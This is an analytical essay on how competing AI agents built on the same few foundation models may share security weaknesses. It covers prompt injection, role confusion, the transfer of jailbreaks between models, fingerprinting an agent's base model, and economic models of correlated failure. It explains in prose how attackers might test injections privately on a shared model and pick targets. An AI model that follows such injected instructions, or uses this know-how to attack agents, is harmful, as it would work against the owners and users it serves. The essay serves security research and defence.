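# Shared foundation models as a common weakness of competing AI agents

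## What competing agents share, and what an exploit is

An AI agent is a product in which a language model reads outside content and takes actions through software tools, such as buying goods, sending mail or editing code. Most firms that sell or use agents do not train the underlying model. They build on a foundation model, a large model that its developer trained on broad data for reuse in many products. According to Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, training a leading model costs so much that only well-resourced developers can do it, so many agents will probably run on a few similar models. Firms that compete for the same customers may then depend on the same model and share its weaknesses. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. The security question is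 whether an attack on one firm's agent also works on its rivals' agents.

Suppose three competing online shops sell kitchen goods. Each has an agent that reads suppliers' listings and orders stock, and all three agents run on the same model. A supplier tries different wordings in a saucepan listing until the first shop's agent pays well above the going price. The same wording may also work on the other two agents.

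Buying agents have gone wrong in roughly the way this invented example describes. In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of agents in simulated marketplaces, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting made the best available purchase every time in a plain shop, but 63.3% of the time once the shop had sponsored placements. Moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 in 60 to 48 in 60. The supplier doesn't have to be dishonest, either. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market for software tools in which sellers' agents rewrote the tool descriptions and buyers' agents chose from the descriptions alone. Under every seller model, the rewritten descriptions claimed more than the vendors' originals.

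For the supplier to succeed at the second shop, three things have to happen. The agent must come across the listing, the wording must mislead the model, and the order must get past the shop's own checks:

P(shop overpays) = P(agent reads the listing) × P(wording misleads the model, given that) × P(order goes through, given both)

If the three probabilities are 90%, 80% and 50%, the shop overpays 36% of the time. Sharing a model directly affects the second probability. The other two depend mostly on what each shop has built around the model, and either can be zero.

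### How an agent is put together

Developers first train a foundation model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). They then train it on sample answers and human ratings to follow instructions and refuse some requests. A firm that wants an agent picks such a model as its base model. The firm can pay to use a model that the developer hosts, but then it never sees the parameters, or weights, which are the numbers set by training. Or it can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can study and change. In many cases it can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own data. Everything else the firm adds is called the scaffold, and consists of the system prompt with its standing instructions, the tools, memory, filters and permissions.

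*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) describes an agent as a loop. An input processor turns a request into a context, which is all the text the model receives. The model, *m*, maps the context to either an answer or a tool call. A processing function runs the tool and builds the next context from the result, and the loop continues until a stopping rule ends it. If *f* stands for all the processing parts, an agent is a pair (*m*, *f*), and the three shops run (*m*, *f*₁), (*m*, *f*₂) and (*m*, *f*₃).

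In this scheme the model has no memory of its own, so its output depends only on the current context. If the three contexts were identical when the listing came in, and the settings matched, the listing's wording would have the same chance of misleading the model at each shop. The three agents still might not fail together, because models choose their tokens with some randomness. Real contexts also differ. One shop's system prompt may set a price ceiling, while another's search tool may return only the title and price of each listing. Only experiments can show how much such differences weaken an attack.

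### Instructions and data in one stream

A context mixes text from parties with very different authority: the shop's instructions, an employee's request, and the supplier's listing. The model receives all of it as a single sequence of tokens. Developers tag each part with a role, such as user or tool output, and train the model to give some roles more authority than others, but the architecture doesn't enforce this.

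NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likens the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone slips database commands into a field meant for data. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that this comparison understates the problem. Programmers can make a database keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token, so an equivalent fix may never come. In the post's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's scoring software to approve it. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises firms to restrict what it can do, because at worst an attacker can use every tool the agent has.

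Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the cause inside the models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. When they ran the classifier on a conversation in which every passage had the user tag, style outweighed the tag: passages written like the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning, at 85% on average, the same as under the correct tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

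The right style to imitate depends on the target model. When Ye and colleagues rephrased their attacks to remove that model's verbal habits but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. A supplier whose wording relied on such habits would presumably do well against a rival that uses the same model and worse against others.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same way, unless something enforces a separation. The proof leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. It also doesn't imply that one text will fool every such model. If the three shops used unrelated models, they would all have the same kind of weakness, but the supplier might still need a different listing for each.

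Separating instructions from data still wouldn't protect the shops completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead even an agent that obeys no outside instructions. For example, a listing could give a false thickness for a pan without containing any instructions.

### Exploits, success rates and transfer

An exploit is an input that reliably makes an agent act against the interests of its user or owner. It may be a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers often call this *indirect* prompt injection because the attacker never talks to the agent. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training forbids, and NIST classes it as an attack by the system's own user. The saucepan supplier is an outsider,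 and it wants the agent to buy saucepans, which is the agent's job and not forbidden. Jailbreak experiments are therefore limited evidence about the shops, because the inputs that defeat a model's refusals may not be the ones that distort its judgment of a price.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to a text will push the output in the desired direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. A supplier facing a hosted model is limited to black-box attacks, but it can open an account with the same developer and test attacks privately on the model the shops use. If the base model is open-weight, the supplier can download a copy and use white-box attacks.

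The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tested attacks, that achieve the attacker's goal. The two denominators can give very different numbers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first method had 392 tries at each request and the second had only one. If a single try works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance becomes 98% after 392 tries. Errors in judging the outcomes also distort the rates. In the paper's worked example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the automated judge makes different mistakes on each.

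Counting repeated tries is fair when attackers really get them. A listing stays online, so if a wording works in 1% of readings and the readings are independent, a shop that reads it a hundred times has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. However, an injection can be present in an agent's context without the attack succeeding, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) treats these as distinct events. For example, all three agents could read the listing while only one overpaid.

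An attack transfers when it is made for one model or product and succeeds against another. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, use a strict definition in which success on the source model implies success on the target. A looser measure is the share of attacks successful against system A that also succeed against system B. This share needs to be compared with the rate at which comparable attacks succeed against B anyway. If both are 70%, the transfer rate shows that B is weak but gives no evidence of what it has in common with A.

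How well attacks appear to transfer between models also depends on which attacks are tested. Bazinska and colleagues ran a game in which players produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. They resubmitted the successful ones to all seven models in the game and kept 210 with the highest average scores. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it favours attacks that work on many models, so results on those 210 would overstate how well an ordinary attack transfers.

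### Four degrees of sharing

Rivals share most when they use the same hosted model with different scaffolds, as the three shops do. They then share any filters the model's developer runs, and the developer can fix a flaw for all of them at once.

Other firms fine-tune their own models from the same weights. The resulting models have different parameters, and it is hard to predict whether training on invoices or customer chats will remove a particular weakness. If the original weights are public, an attacker can develop an exploit on them and try it on the fine-tuned models.

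Models can also share a teacher without sharing weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of models from different families, using only the teacher's answers to harmless instructions. The student's internal representations became more similar to the teacher's. In one pair, a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks built on the student also worked better on the teacher after distillation. The experiment did not test whether two students of the same teacher share weaknesses, though this is plausible.

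The least closely related models are those that different developers trained separately, using similar methods and data. Hammond and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data and training on text written by other models could both make shared failures worse. Among 20 open-weight models, Angell and colleagues found that whenever two were highly similar internally, an attack's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. In dissimilar pairs, attack strength predicted success in some cases but not others, so low similarity did not guarantee safety.

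Transfer should be strongest between agents that share a hosted model and weakest between agents whose models were trained separately, but this ranking considers only *m*, and *f* can change the order. Two shops that use the same model may differ more in practice, if only one has a person approve large orders, than two shops that use different models but both let the agent pay freely. The categories also overlap. When Angell and colleagues distilled one model into another of the same family, similarity hardly changed. They suggest that smaller models in a family have often already learned from a larger one, or from the same data.

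### Transfer, exposure and joint damage

People who warn about shared models often conflate three claims: that an exploit transfers, that many firms are exposed at once, and that the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate losses.

A laboratory can test transfer if it gives both agents identical input and the same number of tries, judges their results the same way, and compares the outcome with how often attacks in general succeed against the target.

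Testing models cannot establish which firms are exposed to an exploit. That depends on which version of the model each shop currently runs, whether its agent reads this supplier's listings, what the agent may do without asking, and how fast a warning would spread. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot measure how likely an agent is to retrieve a poisoned document. An exploit might work on all three shops' agents in the laboratory even though two of the shops never deal with the supplier. A supplier who writes a separate listing for each shop can also hit all three without any exploit transferring between agents. NIST warns that a foundation model's vulnerabilities can reach a wide range of applications, and Hammond and colleagues warn that agents on similar models will share security holes. Both reason from how the industry is organised, which makes wide exposure likely,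 but neither measures it.

The claim about damage is that L(all three together) > L₁ + L₂ + L₃, where L is a loss. If each shop overpays by €1,000, the total is €3,000 whether it happens on one afternoon or over three months. Correlated failure, the tendency of systems to fail on the same inputs more often than chance would produce, bunches losses together but need not raise their average. The total exceeds the sum only if the losses make one another worse, for instance if three big orders at an inflated price push up what every other buyer pays. Losses can also reduce one another. If the first shop buys the supplier's entire stock, there are no saucepans left for the others to overpay for. Testing the claim requires comparing the losses when firms fail together with the losses when the same firms fail one at a time. That takes a market simulation, or a well-documented incident with a believable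 estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

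## How many agents rest on the same few models

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that competing agents share models. It catalogued 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, nearly all of which rely on three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, where developers tend to run their own models, so the number relying on these three families is probably nearer 25 than 30. Some of the agents that use them are the model developers' own products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Others come from firms that depend on an outside supplier. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build agents for routine office work, supports only OpenAI's models.

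Staufer and colleagues started from 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that the public could use and that could make at least three tool calls on their own. Each product also had to be popular or come from a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion, so the sample leans towards large companies. They selected 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. The sample leaves out tools that only write code and agents that firms build for internal use, so the three kitchen shops' ordering agents wouldn't qualify. The entries are based on public documents and companies' corrections, but only four of the 30 companies sent substantive comments.

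The chance that two rival agents use the same model family depends on how the market divides among the three families. If each family had a third of the agents, two agents chosen at random would share a family a third of the time. With shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, they would share one 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. Two agents in the same family might still use different models, because a family contains many versions.

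There is less evidence on businesses in general. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies from mid-2025 in which 62% were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure doesn't show which models the agents run on.

### Open-weight models and their descendants

Among models that anyone can download, a different family, Alibaba's Qwen, leads. *Two Loops* (Luong, March 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reported that Qwen models had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, more than any other family there. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site and found that families vary widely in size and structure. Members of a family had more traits in common than unrelated models did. But the study tracked changes in traits such as licences, languages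 and documentation, so the resemblance is not evidence about security.

The size of a family depends on what counts as a descendant. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses a strict definition, in which every model except the original has exactly one parent:

θ(child) = FT(θ(parent), D)

Here θ stands for a model's parameters, and FT for fine-tuning on a dataset D. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also counts compressed models and models merged with others, and a merged model has several parents. Neither definition covers distillation, which transfers no weights.

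That gap may be large. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale. If so, a Chinese open-weight model and an American hosted one could share a teacher model despite belonging to separate family trees. Angell and colleagues' experiments suggest this would make them somewhat more alike.

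Figures on actual use of open-weight models are patchy. The newsletter Memorandum puts Chinese open models at nearly 30% of queries in some weeks on OpenRouter, a service offering more than 400 models. It also quotes the investor Martin Casado's estimate of a roughly 80% chance that a US startup runs on Chinese models. Casado meant only startups that pitch with open-weight models, and his estimate is an impression.

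### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, for the news site The Record, that the two committee chairs had focused on Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairs found that firms adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good.

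IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives figures for Airbnb and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could drop most of the others almost at once. If the embedded model had a known flaw that the firm couldn't fix in some other way, attackers could have six months to exploit it.

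Sales figures would not include Airbnb's or DoorDash's use of Chinese models, because neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything. Downloads are an alternative measure. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since one download may serve millions of customers or none.

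The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, lists the models' origins, training data and possible distillation among the subjects of the inquiry, along with how companies acquire them. The committees were not studying shared weaknesses, and the three companies are not close competitors. A flaw in Qwen that disrupted Airbnb's customer service would be more relevant here if other travel sites also used Qwen, but three case studies can't show whether they do.

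### Products that do not name their base model

Coding tools provide a clearer case of rivals with related models. In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own model without naming the model underneath. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer inspected Cursor's traffic and found an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and it soon did so again.

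Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor first trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts coding tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. A Cursor executive said publicly that about a quarter of the total computing had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2 is therefore much more than a renamed copy of Kimi, and experiments would be needed to determine whether Kimi's weaknesses survived the additional training.

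Cognition, a direct rival of Cursor that makes the coding agent Devin, announced that it had also built on Kimi, using Kimi K2.7 as the base for its SWE-1.7 model. It acknowledged concerns about Chinese base models and said it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically for trustworthiness. The two products' base models come from the same developer but are different versions.

Customers could not have made this comparison a year earlier. In October 2025, Cursor and Windsurf, Cognition's coding tool, released new models on the same day. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, noted that neither company seemed willing to name the base model its new model was built on.

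### Identifying a model from its answers

Outsiders don't always need a leaked identifier. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, identified models from their answers to trivial questions, such as a request for a random number between 1 and 100. Language models are bad at being random, and each is bad in its own way: Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, usually 30 times each, and treated the frequencies of the answers as a fingerprint. The distance between models A and B is the average, over all 40 combinations of question and language, of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

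JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies for one question. KL is a standard measure of how far one set of frequencies departs from another, given here in bits. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. Bruckner split one model's answers in half and found a median distance of 0.140 between the halves, compared with 0.463 between different models.

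Bruckner's method works well for checking a claim about which model is running. When the cut-off was set to make the false alarm and miss rates equal, both were 7.3%. About 120 questions were enough to bring them to 10.6%, and the whole study cost $34.44. Identifying an unknown model's family is harder. The method got it right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

The study also found a possible case of hidden sharing. The software company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but its distance from one open-weight Qwen model was 0.141, about what two samples from a single model would give. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no accusation. Writer's agent is one of the 30 in the AI Agent Index, but the index records what companies disclose, so it could not have detected such a match.

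A fingerprint can also point to the wrong base model. NVIDIA documents that it made one of its Nemotron models from Meta's Llama, but that model's fingerprint was closer to Qwen's than to any Llama model's. Bruckner attributes this to heavy further training that overwrote the original habits. A match is therefore better evidence that two models share an origin than a mismatch is that they don't.

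Fingerprinting a finished agent would be harder. Bruckner wrote the system prompt, switched off the models' reasoning and left out models that always reason before they answer. A supplier dealing with a shop's ordering agent controls none of this, and the agent may never answer a question about random numbers.

### What attackers and firms gain from knowing

An attacker who knows which base model an agent uses can test attacks on that model in private. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to prepare for several candidate models or experiment on the live agent, where failed attempts may raise an alarm. Even an unreliable guess at the model family reduces the number of candidates. An attacker who also knows which rival agents use the same model knows which ones to try next.

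An outsider can also identify the hardware and software that run a model. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) found that they leave small numerical traces in the model's text. Researchers had recently disclosed critical vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, two programs that firms use to run models. Firms with unrelated models may therefore share a flaw if they run them on the same software.

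A firm that buys agents may not know which models it depends on. Suppose it buys coding agents from two vendors so that one can take over if an attacker compromises the other. If both vendors started from the same open-weight model without saying so, the backup may offer less protection than the firm thinks. The firm may also ignore a public warning about that model because the model's name appears on neither product.

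The House committee chairs proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. The Trump administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story. Such a rule would reveal some hidden sharing, but it would not require two rivals to disclose that they use the same American model.

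Disclosing which model an agent uses helps only if the name is accurate. Bruckner cites an audit of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, which found that 11 of the services gave answers statistically incompatible with the weights Meta published. The cause may be harmless, such as compression to save money. But a firm that used one of those 11 services and tested the official model for a weakness would not have tested the exact model it was running.

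### Products, decisions and money

GPT, Claude and Gemini dominate one of these surveys and Qwen another because the surveys count different things, so both results can be right. Most agents in the Index run on closed models, which nobody can download from Hugging Face. Airbnb's customer-service assistant is too specialised for the Index.

Neither survey measures how much depends on each model. A count of derivatives on Hugging Face gives the same weight to one that a student uploaded and forgot as to one that answers thousands of customers a day. Query counts come closer to counting decisions, but a query can be anything from a request for a joke to the approval of a large payment. To estimate possible losses, a researcher would need to know how many purchases or payments each model handles, how large they are and how many go through without a person's approval.

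Many products also use several models. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index explicitly let users choose among providers. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* says the company works with all the major model developers and tests models on more than 100 categories of software tasks so that it can match the model to the job. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* says Cursor sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models long before it had its own. Counting such a product under a single model family misstates its exposure. If a firm sends a quarter of its tasks to a vulnerable model, an exploit against that model can directly reach at most that quarter. But the firm is exposed to flaws in every model it uses, and an attacker who can influence which model gets a task may be able to direct that task to the weakest one.

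Having the same model supplier does not prove that two agents share a weakness. Two shops that both use GPT may run versions released a year apart, and the developer may have fixed a flaw in one version that remains in the other. A survey could correctly list Composer 2 and SWE-1.7 as built on Kimi, but only testing both models would show whether an attack on one also works on the other.

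## The theory of shared weaknesses

### The argument over Windows

Security researchers argued about shared software long before firms had AI agents. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, held that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security risk. By one estimate they cite, Windows had 94% of the US consumer market in 2002. When a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, reached a new machine, that machine therefore probably ran Windows too. The worms Nimda and Slammer had recently attacked millions of Windows computers, and Geer and colleagues call this kind of spread cascade failure.

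Geer and colleagues distinguish redundancy from diversification. A spare server protects a firm against random breakdowns, but a worm can take down both servers if they have the same flaw. Only using a different kind of computer protects against that. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, and claimed that this "would moot monoculture risk". That claim goes too far, because a worm that picks targets at random would find a vulnerable machine about half as often and so spread more slowly, but it could still reach half the industry. The Nimda worm had also already used five separate vulnerabilities, and an attacker who can combine five flaws in one system may be able to exploit one flaw in each of two systems.

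Some of the criticism concerned the paper's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. *CCIA Microsoft report*, a mailing-list post from October 2003, pointed out that this lobbying group's members included fierce competitors of Microsoft, such as Sun and Oracle. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the partnership with the association may have undermined the researchers' independence, and quoted a critic who found the paper "a bit one-sided". The association said the researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Geer's employer, the security firm @stake, fired him, saying it hadn't approved the paper's release, according to the digital-rights group EDRi. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed that the Microsoft monoculture was a global security risk but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory".

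Who published the paper doesn't affect whether worms spread faster among identical machines. A more serious problem is that Geer and colleagues criticize Windows for being both dominant and very complex. From the size of its code, they inferred that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as other operating systems. If they were right, some of the damage came from poor quality, and an equally dominant but better-built system would have suffered less.

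The comparison with agents is also imperfect because a saucepan listing, unlike a worm, doesn't copy itself. Hammond and colleagues describe experiments in which malicious content did spread between agents that exchange messages. In one, a single image compromised a network of up to a million agents. But the three kitchen shops' agents don't exchange messages, so the supplier has to show the listing to each one separately.

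### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Geer and colleagues were worried about attacks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing an algorithm can do harm even without one. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or use a ranking from an outside vendor. Both kinds of ranking contain random errors. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate, but two firms that use it get the same list with the same errors. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

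Suppose, for illustration, that three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own evaluators put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If the errors follow the Mallows model, a standard one in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order, a firm's average hire is worth:

| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
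|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses its own evaluators** | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore use it and get 61.8 each, although they would each get 62.1 if neither used it.

The position of the firm that hires second explains why. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the second candidate on the list, because the first has already been hired. Its own evaluators would give it an independent opinion. If their favourite is still available, that candidate is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. The firm loses this advantage when it shares the algorithm, but it still uses the algorithm if it is accurate enough to make up for the loss. However, a firm with an accurate algorithm also takes the best candidate from its rival more often, and neither firm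 takes that harm into account.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Write V(A, H) for the value to a firm that uses the algorithm while its rival uses human evaluators, and so on. Kleinberg and Raghavan first find the accuracy at which a firm facing a rival with the algorithm doesn't care which method it uses:

V(A, A) = V(H, A) < V(H, H)

The inequality holds because a firm does better against a less accurate rival. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, V(A, A) rises above V(H, A) but stays below V(H, H). Each firm now strictly prefers the algorithm, even though both would be better off if neither had it.

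The losses in their examples are small, about 4% in one case with two firms and 0.551 against 0.552 per firm in a case with three. The result also depends on how the errors arise. Sharing makes no difference under Plackett–Luce, another standard model of ranking errors, and in one test with 15 candidates a firm did better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy. Both firms gain from the algorithm if it is much better than the evaluators. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the total loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But such limits usually compare two positive totals, and Kleinberg and Raghavan show that when bad hires cost more than they produce, sharing can turn a positive total into a negative one.

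The theoretical model's incentive also applies to the kitchen shops. Each shop picks the foundation model that serves it best and ignores the effect on the others, much as sellers who rewrite listings to appeal to shopping agents can end up in a prisoner's dilemma. But an exploit does damage differently than in the theoretical model, because one shop can overpay for saucepans without taking anything from its rivals.

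### How correlation bunches losses

Suppose each of *N* firms has a probability *p* of falling to an exploit in a given year. Let *r* be the correlation between any two firms' outcomes, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. Set *X*ᵢ to 1 if firm *i* falls and to 0 if it doesn't. Each *X*ᵢ then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair has covariance *rp*(1 − *p*). The number of firms hit is the sum of the *X*ᵢ, so its mean is *Np*. Its variance is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, since each pair counts twice:

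Variance = *Np*(1 − *p*) + *N*(*N* − 1)*rp*(1 − *p*) = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

In an invented case with ten firms and *p* = 0.05, an average of 0.5 firms fall each year, whatever *r* is. The variance is 0.475 if the firms are independent and 4.75 if they always fall together. The chance that all ten fall in the same year rises from about 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 20.

For values in between, *r* alone doesn't determine the chance of a total collapse. Suppose *r* = 0.3 because in 30% of years a single event determines whether all ten firms fall or none do, while in the other years they are independent. All ten then fall about once in 67 years. The same correlation can arise if each firm separately has a 55% chance of being tied to the common event in any year, but then all ten fall together only about once in 5,500 years. Researchers have measured how often pairs of language models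 err together, but even an exact figure for every pair would not determine the chance that all of them fail at once.

A firm that looks only at its own losses has no reason to care about *r*, because its own risk is 5% whatever the value of *r*. But *r* does matter to anyone exposed to many firms at once, such as an insurer that covers all ten or a customer who counts on being able to switch to another firm.

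The same conflict appears when firms choose between models. Suppose model A fails 4% of the time and model B 6%. If two firms both choose A, and it always fails for both at once, they fail together 4% of the time. If one chooses B instead and the failures are independent, they fail together only 0.04 × 0.06 = 0.24% of the time. But the firm that chooses B raises its own risk from 4% to 6%, and the chance that at least one firm fails rises from 4% to 9.8%.

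Whether splitting is worth it depends on how much worse a joint failure is. If a firm loses *L* when it fails, and a joint failure does extra damage *D* on top of the two separate losses, the expected losses are:

- both choose A: 0.08*L* + 0.04*D*
- one chooses each: 0.10*L* + 0.0024*D*

Splitting is better when *D* is more than about 0.53*L*. If joint failures do no extra damage, both firms should choose A. The benefit of splitting also shrinks if A and B tend to fail on the same inputs. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, firms that split would still fail together 1.6% of the time.

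### What transfer is worth to an attacker

So far *p* has been fixed, as it would be for a hardware fault. An attacker decides whether to attack at all, and sharing can affect that decision. Suppose that finding an exploit costs *C*, that each firm it works on yields *G*, and that after the first firm a share *t* of the other *N* − 1 also fall. The attack pays when:

*G*[1 + (*N* − 1)*t*] > *C*

With invented values of *C* = €100,000, *G* = €20,000 and *N* = 10, the break-even point is *t* = 0.44. If the exploit doesn't transfer, the attacker loses €80,000. If it works on all ten targets, the attacker makes a profit of €100,000.

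This means more sharing can raise the average loss, not just bunch losses together. Below the break-even point, a rational attacker doesn't strike, so no firm loses anything. Just above it, the attacker strikes and hits about five firms.

The number of firms matters as much as the transfer rate. With five or fewer, the attack can't make a profit even if it succeeds against every firm. With 100 firms, it breaks even at *t* = 0.04. A very popular model could therefore attract attackers even if most exploits fail on most of the products built on it. The calculation leaves out the money the attacker may have to spend adapting the exploit to each firm and the possibility that the first victim warns the rest, both of which would help the defenders. If a single firm yields more than *C*, the attack is profitable without any transfer, so diversity wouldn't deter the attacker.

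### What sharing has in its favour

If ten firms use ten models, up to ten developers have to discover a weakness and repair it. If they all use one hosted model, a single repair can protect everyone the same day. A developer with many customers can also spread the cost of security staff and testing across all of them, so the most common model may be the best defended. If this cuts each firm's risk in the earlier example from 5% to 1%, but the ten firms are now always hit together, the average number of firms hit drops from 0.5 a year to 0.1, while the chance that all ten are hit at once rises from 1 in 10 trillion to 1 in 100. Most of the firms would prefer the shared model, though an insurer might prefer that they use separate ones.

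A repair helps only once firms install it. When Slammer struck, the patch for the flaw it used was six months old. Geer and colleagues explain that many ordinary users didn't know how to apply patches, while operators of critical systems feared that a patch might break something. DoorDash's estimate that replacing one embedded model would take six months suggests that firms running downloaded models could face the same delay. The developer of a hosted model can make the change itself.

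Hammond and colleagues warn that a single update by a model developer could also inadvertently cut off large numbers of agents and applications, or connect them to one another. They recommend releasing updates gradually, using a variety of models, and watching for agents that behave alike. Gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but it leaves some firms exposed for longer when the update repairs a known flaw.

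### Does the defence of monoculture cover attacks?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) is the most thorough defence of shared algorithms. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. They focus on hiring, and acknowledge only in a footnote that the comparison with crop failure also applies to computer security, so some of their arguments may not hold when someone is trying to exploit the algorithm.

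Hedden and Raghavan first address the complaint that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 100 candidates apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, and a shared algorithm only changes which ten. Exploits usually have no such limit, since all three shops can overpay. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument is weaker when the number of places isn't fixed. For example, every film award jury can honour the same actor, so juries that share a ranking would probably exclude more people.

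Their discussion of gaming is closer to the security question. With one algorithm, everyone who wants to cheat has the same target, and they cite an earlier model in which gaming is most worthwhile when there is only one evaluation to beat. They reply that someone facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its algorithm. That is true, but the cheater then gets only one firm's money. In the invented case above, an attacker who targeted one firm would lose €80,000, so diversity would deter the attack, but it wouldn't deter one that cost less than €20,000.

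Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one that all the firms share. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates, in which the firms used either one noisy set of scores, separate noisy scores, or the average of all the separate scores. Firms picked the best candidates with the shared average, slightly weaker ones with separate scores, and the weakest with the single set. The average wins because independent errors cancel out, but the errors an attacker causes aren't independent. They also describe giving each candidate the highest score from any of the algorithms. This would be a poor choice for the kitchen shops, since a supplier would only have to fool the most vulnerable model. An average is safer, though one very inflated score can still shift it. With a majority vote, the supplier would have to fool more than half of the models with the same listing.

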